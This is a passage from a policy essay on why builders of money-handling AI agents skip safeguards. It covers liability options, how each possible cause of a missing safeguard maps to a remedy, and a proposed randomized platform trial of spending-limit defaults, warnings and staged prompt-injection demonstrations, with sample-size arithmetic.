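New EU product liability rules apply to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. They cover software, don't require the victim to prove negligence, and don't let a manufacturer exclude its liability by contract. But they compensate individuals for harm such as injury, damaged property and destroyed personal data. They wouldn't cover the shop's losses from fraudulent refunds or money that a customer later lost to a scammer.

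### Making someone pay for the harm

Liability addresses external cost by making the person who chooses the safeguards pay for other people's losses. In the earlier example, the lamp shop owner would buy the $200 safeguard package if she had to cover her customers' $12,000 loss as well as her own $8,000.

She may expect to pay much less, though. If customers trace only one theft in five to her shop, an attack costs her $10,400 on average, so the package saves her only $156 and she still declines it. It would be worth buying only if she expected to pay at least about 45% of her customers' losses. Bankruptcy also limits what she would pay, because a shop with $3,000 left after an attack can't pay out $12,000. And an owner who puts the yearly chance of an attack below about 1.3% will decline the package even if she expects to pay every claim.

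A platform may be a better target for liability than a builder, because it can protect many builders at once. Suppose protection costs each shop owner $200 a year, but a platform hosting 10,000 shops can provide the same protection to all of them for $500,000, or $50 per shop. The Frontier Model Forum argues that security guidance should match the parts of an agent that each party controls. Liability could follow the same principle, with the platform liable for the settings it supplies and the builder for any limits she removes.

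Platforms could try to avoid claims by getting builders to remove the limits. A platform might make its refund cap so strict that every shop had to click "I accept responsibility" on the first day. Several of the developers in China, where complaints about sign-up agreements were common, wanted the law to hold platforms to account. A contract between the platform and the shop shouldn't settle what either owes to a customer who never signed it. Courts could also ask whether a typical shop could do its normal work under the default.

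A serious objection to broad rules is that they would burden small builders. Nine of the 28 developers said a lack of time, money or computing power held back their security work. An annual audit could cost a one-person shop more than its expected loss from attacks. But the rules could depend on what an agent can do. They could require a spending limit for an agent that reads strangers' messages and can send money, and require nothing for one that only drafts advertisements.

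Checkbox compliance is hard to prevent. An owner who clicks without reading would satisfy a rule that requires "human approval", and one who ignores the results would satisfy a rule that requires a scan. Regulators can avoid some of this by requiring a testable result, for example that the agent can't refund more than a set amount without a second proof of identity.

When a platform tightens its rules, some builders will move to laxer tools, and the most reckless may be the most likely to leave. The platform may then look safer while the total number of unprotected agents stays the same. A limit set by the payment company would still apply to the builders who left. Nobody has measured how many builders leave, so the risk is a good reason to count departures but doesn't justify dropping the requirements.

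### Which measures fit which explanation

If one explanation accounts for most missing safeguards, some measures should work much better than others:

| Why the safeguard is missing | What should help | What should do little |
|---|---|---|
| The builder doesn't know about the attack | A specific warning as she connects an account | Liability for a risk she hasn't considered |
| Quiet months make her feel safe | A staged attack, or figures from many similar shops | A general reminder to be careful |
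| She can't easily picture an attack | A staged attack or a vivid case, with a limit she can set at once | A list of probabilities |
| She thinks the platform handles it | A clear statement of what it leaves to her | More detail about how attacks work |
| It takes too much daily effort | A sandbox or an automatic check | Warnings |
| She keeps putting it off | A default or a deadline | More information |
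| Other people bear the harm | Liability, or a rule she can't skip | Facts about her own losses |

A default should raise uptake under almost every explanation, so its success wouldn't show which one is right. Google's and GitHub's results for MFA have the same limitation. Builders' responses when a default gets in their way are more informative. Effort matters if they turn it off after one blocked refund, but if they keep it and add an exception, they had probably just never got round to setting a limit.

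### A trial on a builder platform

A platform could compare these measures by randomly assigning builders to four groups when they connect an account that can send money. The control group would see the usual setup page. In the default group, a spending limit based on the shop's normal payments would already be on. The warning group would read a short description of prompt injection, and the last group would see the result of a staged attack on their own agent. The same limit would be available to all four groups, and the warning and the staged attack would end with the same button to turn it on, so that neither group had an easier setup.

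The main outcome would be the share of builders whose limit was still active after 90 days. The platform should check this by reading the settings and by attempting a harmless test payment above the limit. It should also decide in advance how high a limit can be and still count. It should randomize by builder rather than by agent, because otherwise someone with two agents could end up in two groups.

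To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 25%, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about this many builders:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.75) / 0.05² ≈ 1,090

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The second bracket measures how much the results vary by chance, and 0.05 is the difference to detect. Rounding up gives 1,100 per group, or 4,400 in all. Comparing three groups with the control creates three chances of a false result, and a simple correction for this raises the number to about 1,460 per group.

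The platform must include builders who leave when it calculates uptake. Suppose that after 90 days, 700 of the 1,100 builders in the default group have a working limit, 200 have turned it off and 200 have left the platform. Uptake is 64%. Excluding the 200 who left would raise it to 78% and make a default that drove people away look better than it was. The platform should also report how many legitimate payments each limit blocked and how many builders asked for help.

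If the warning works about as well as the staged attack, many builders probably didn't know about the danger. If only the staged attack works, the obstacle is more likely a history without attacks or a lack of vivid examples. If neither works but most people keep the default, procrastination is a better explanation. The trial wouldn't test liability. A platform could study part of that question separately by offering some builders coverage for their customers' losses only if the builders kept a limit on.

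Ninety days is also too short to show whether the limits prevent losses. If each builder has a 2% yearly chance of a harmful attack, 1,100 unprotected builders would suffer only about five in that time, and might not notice all of them.
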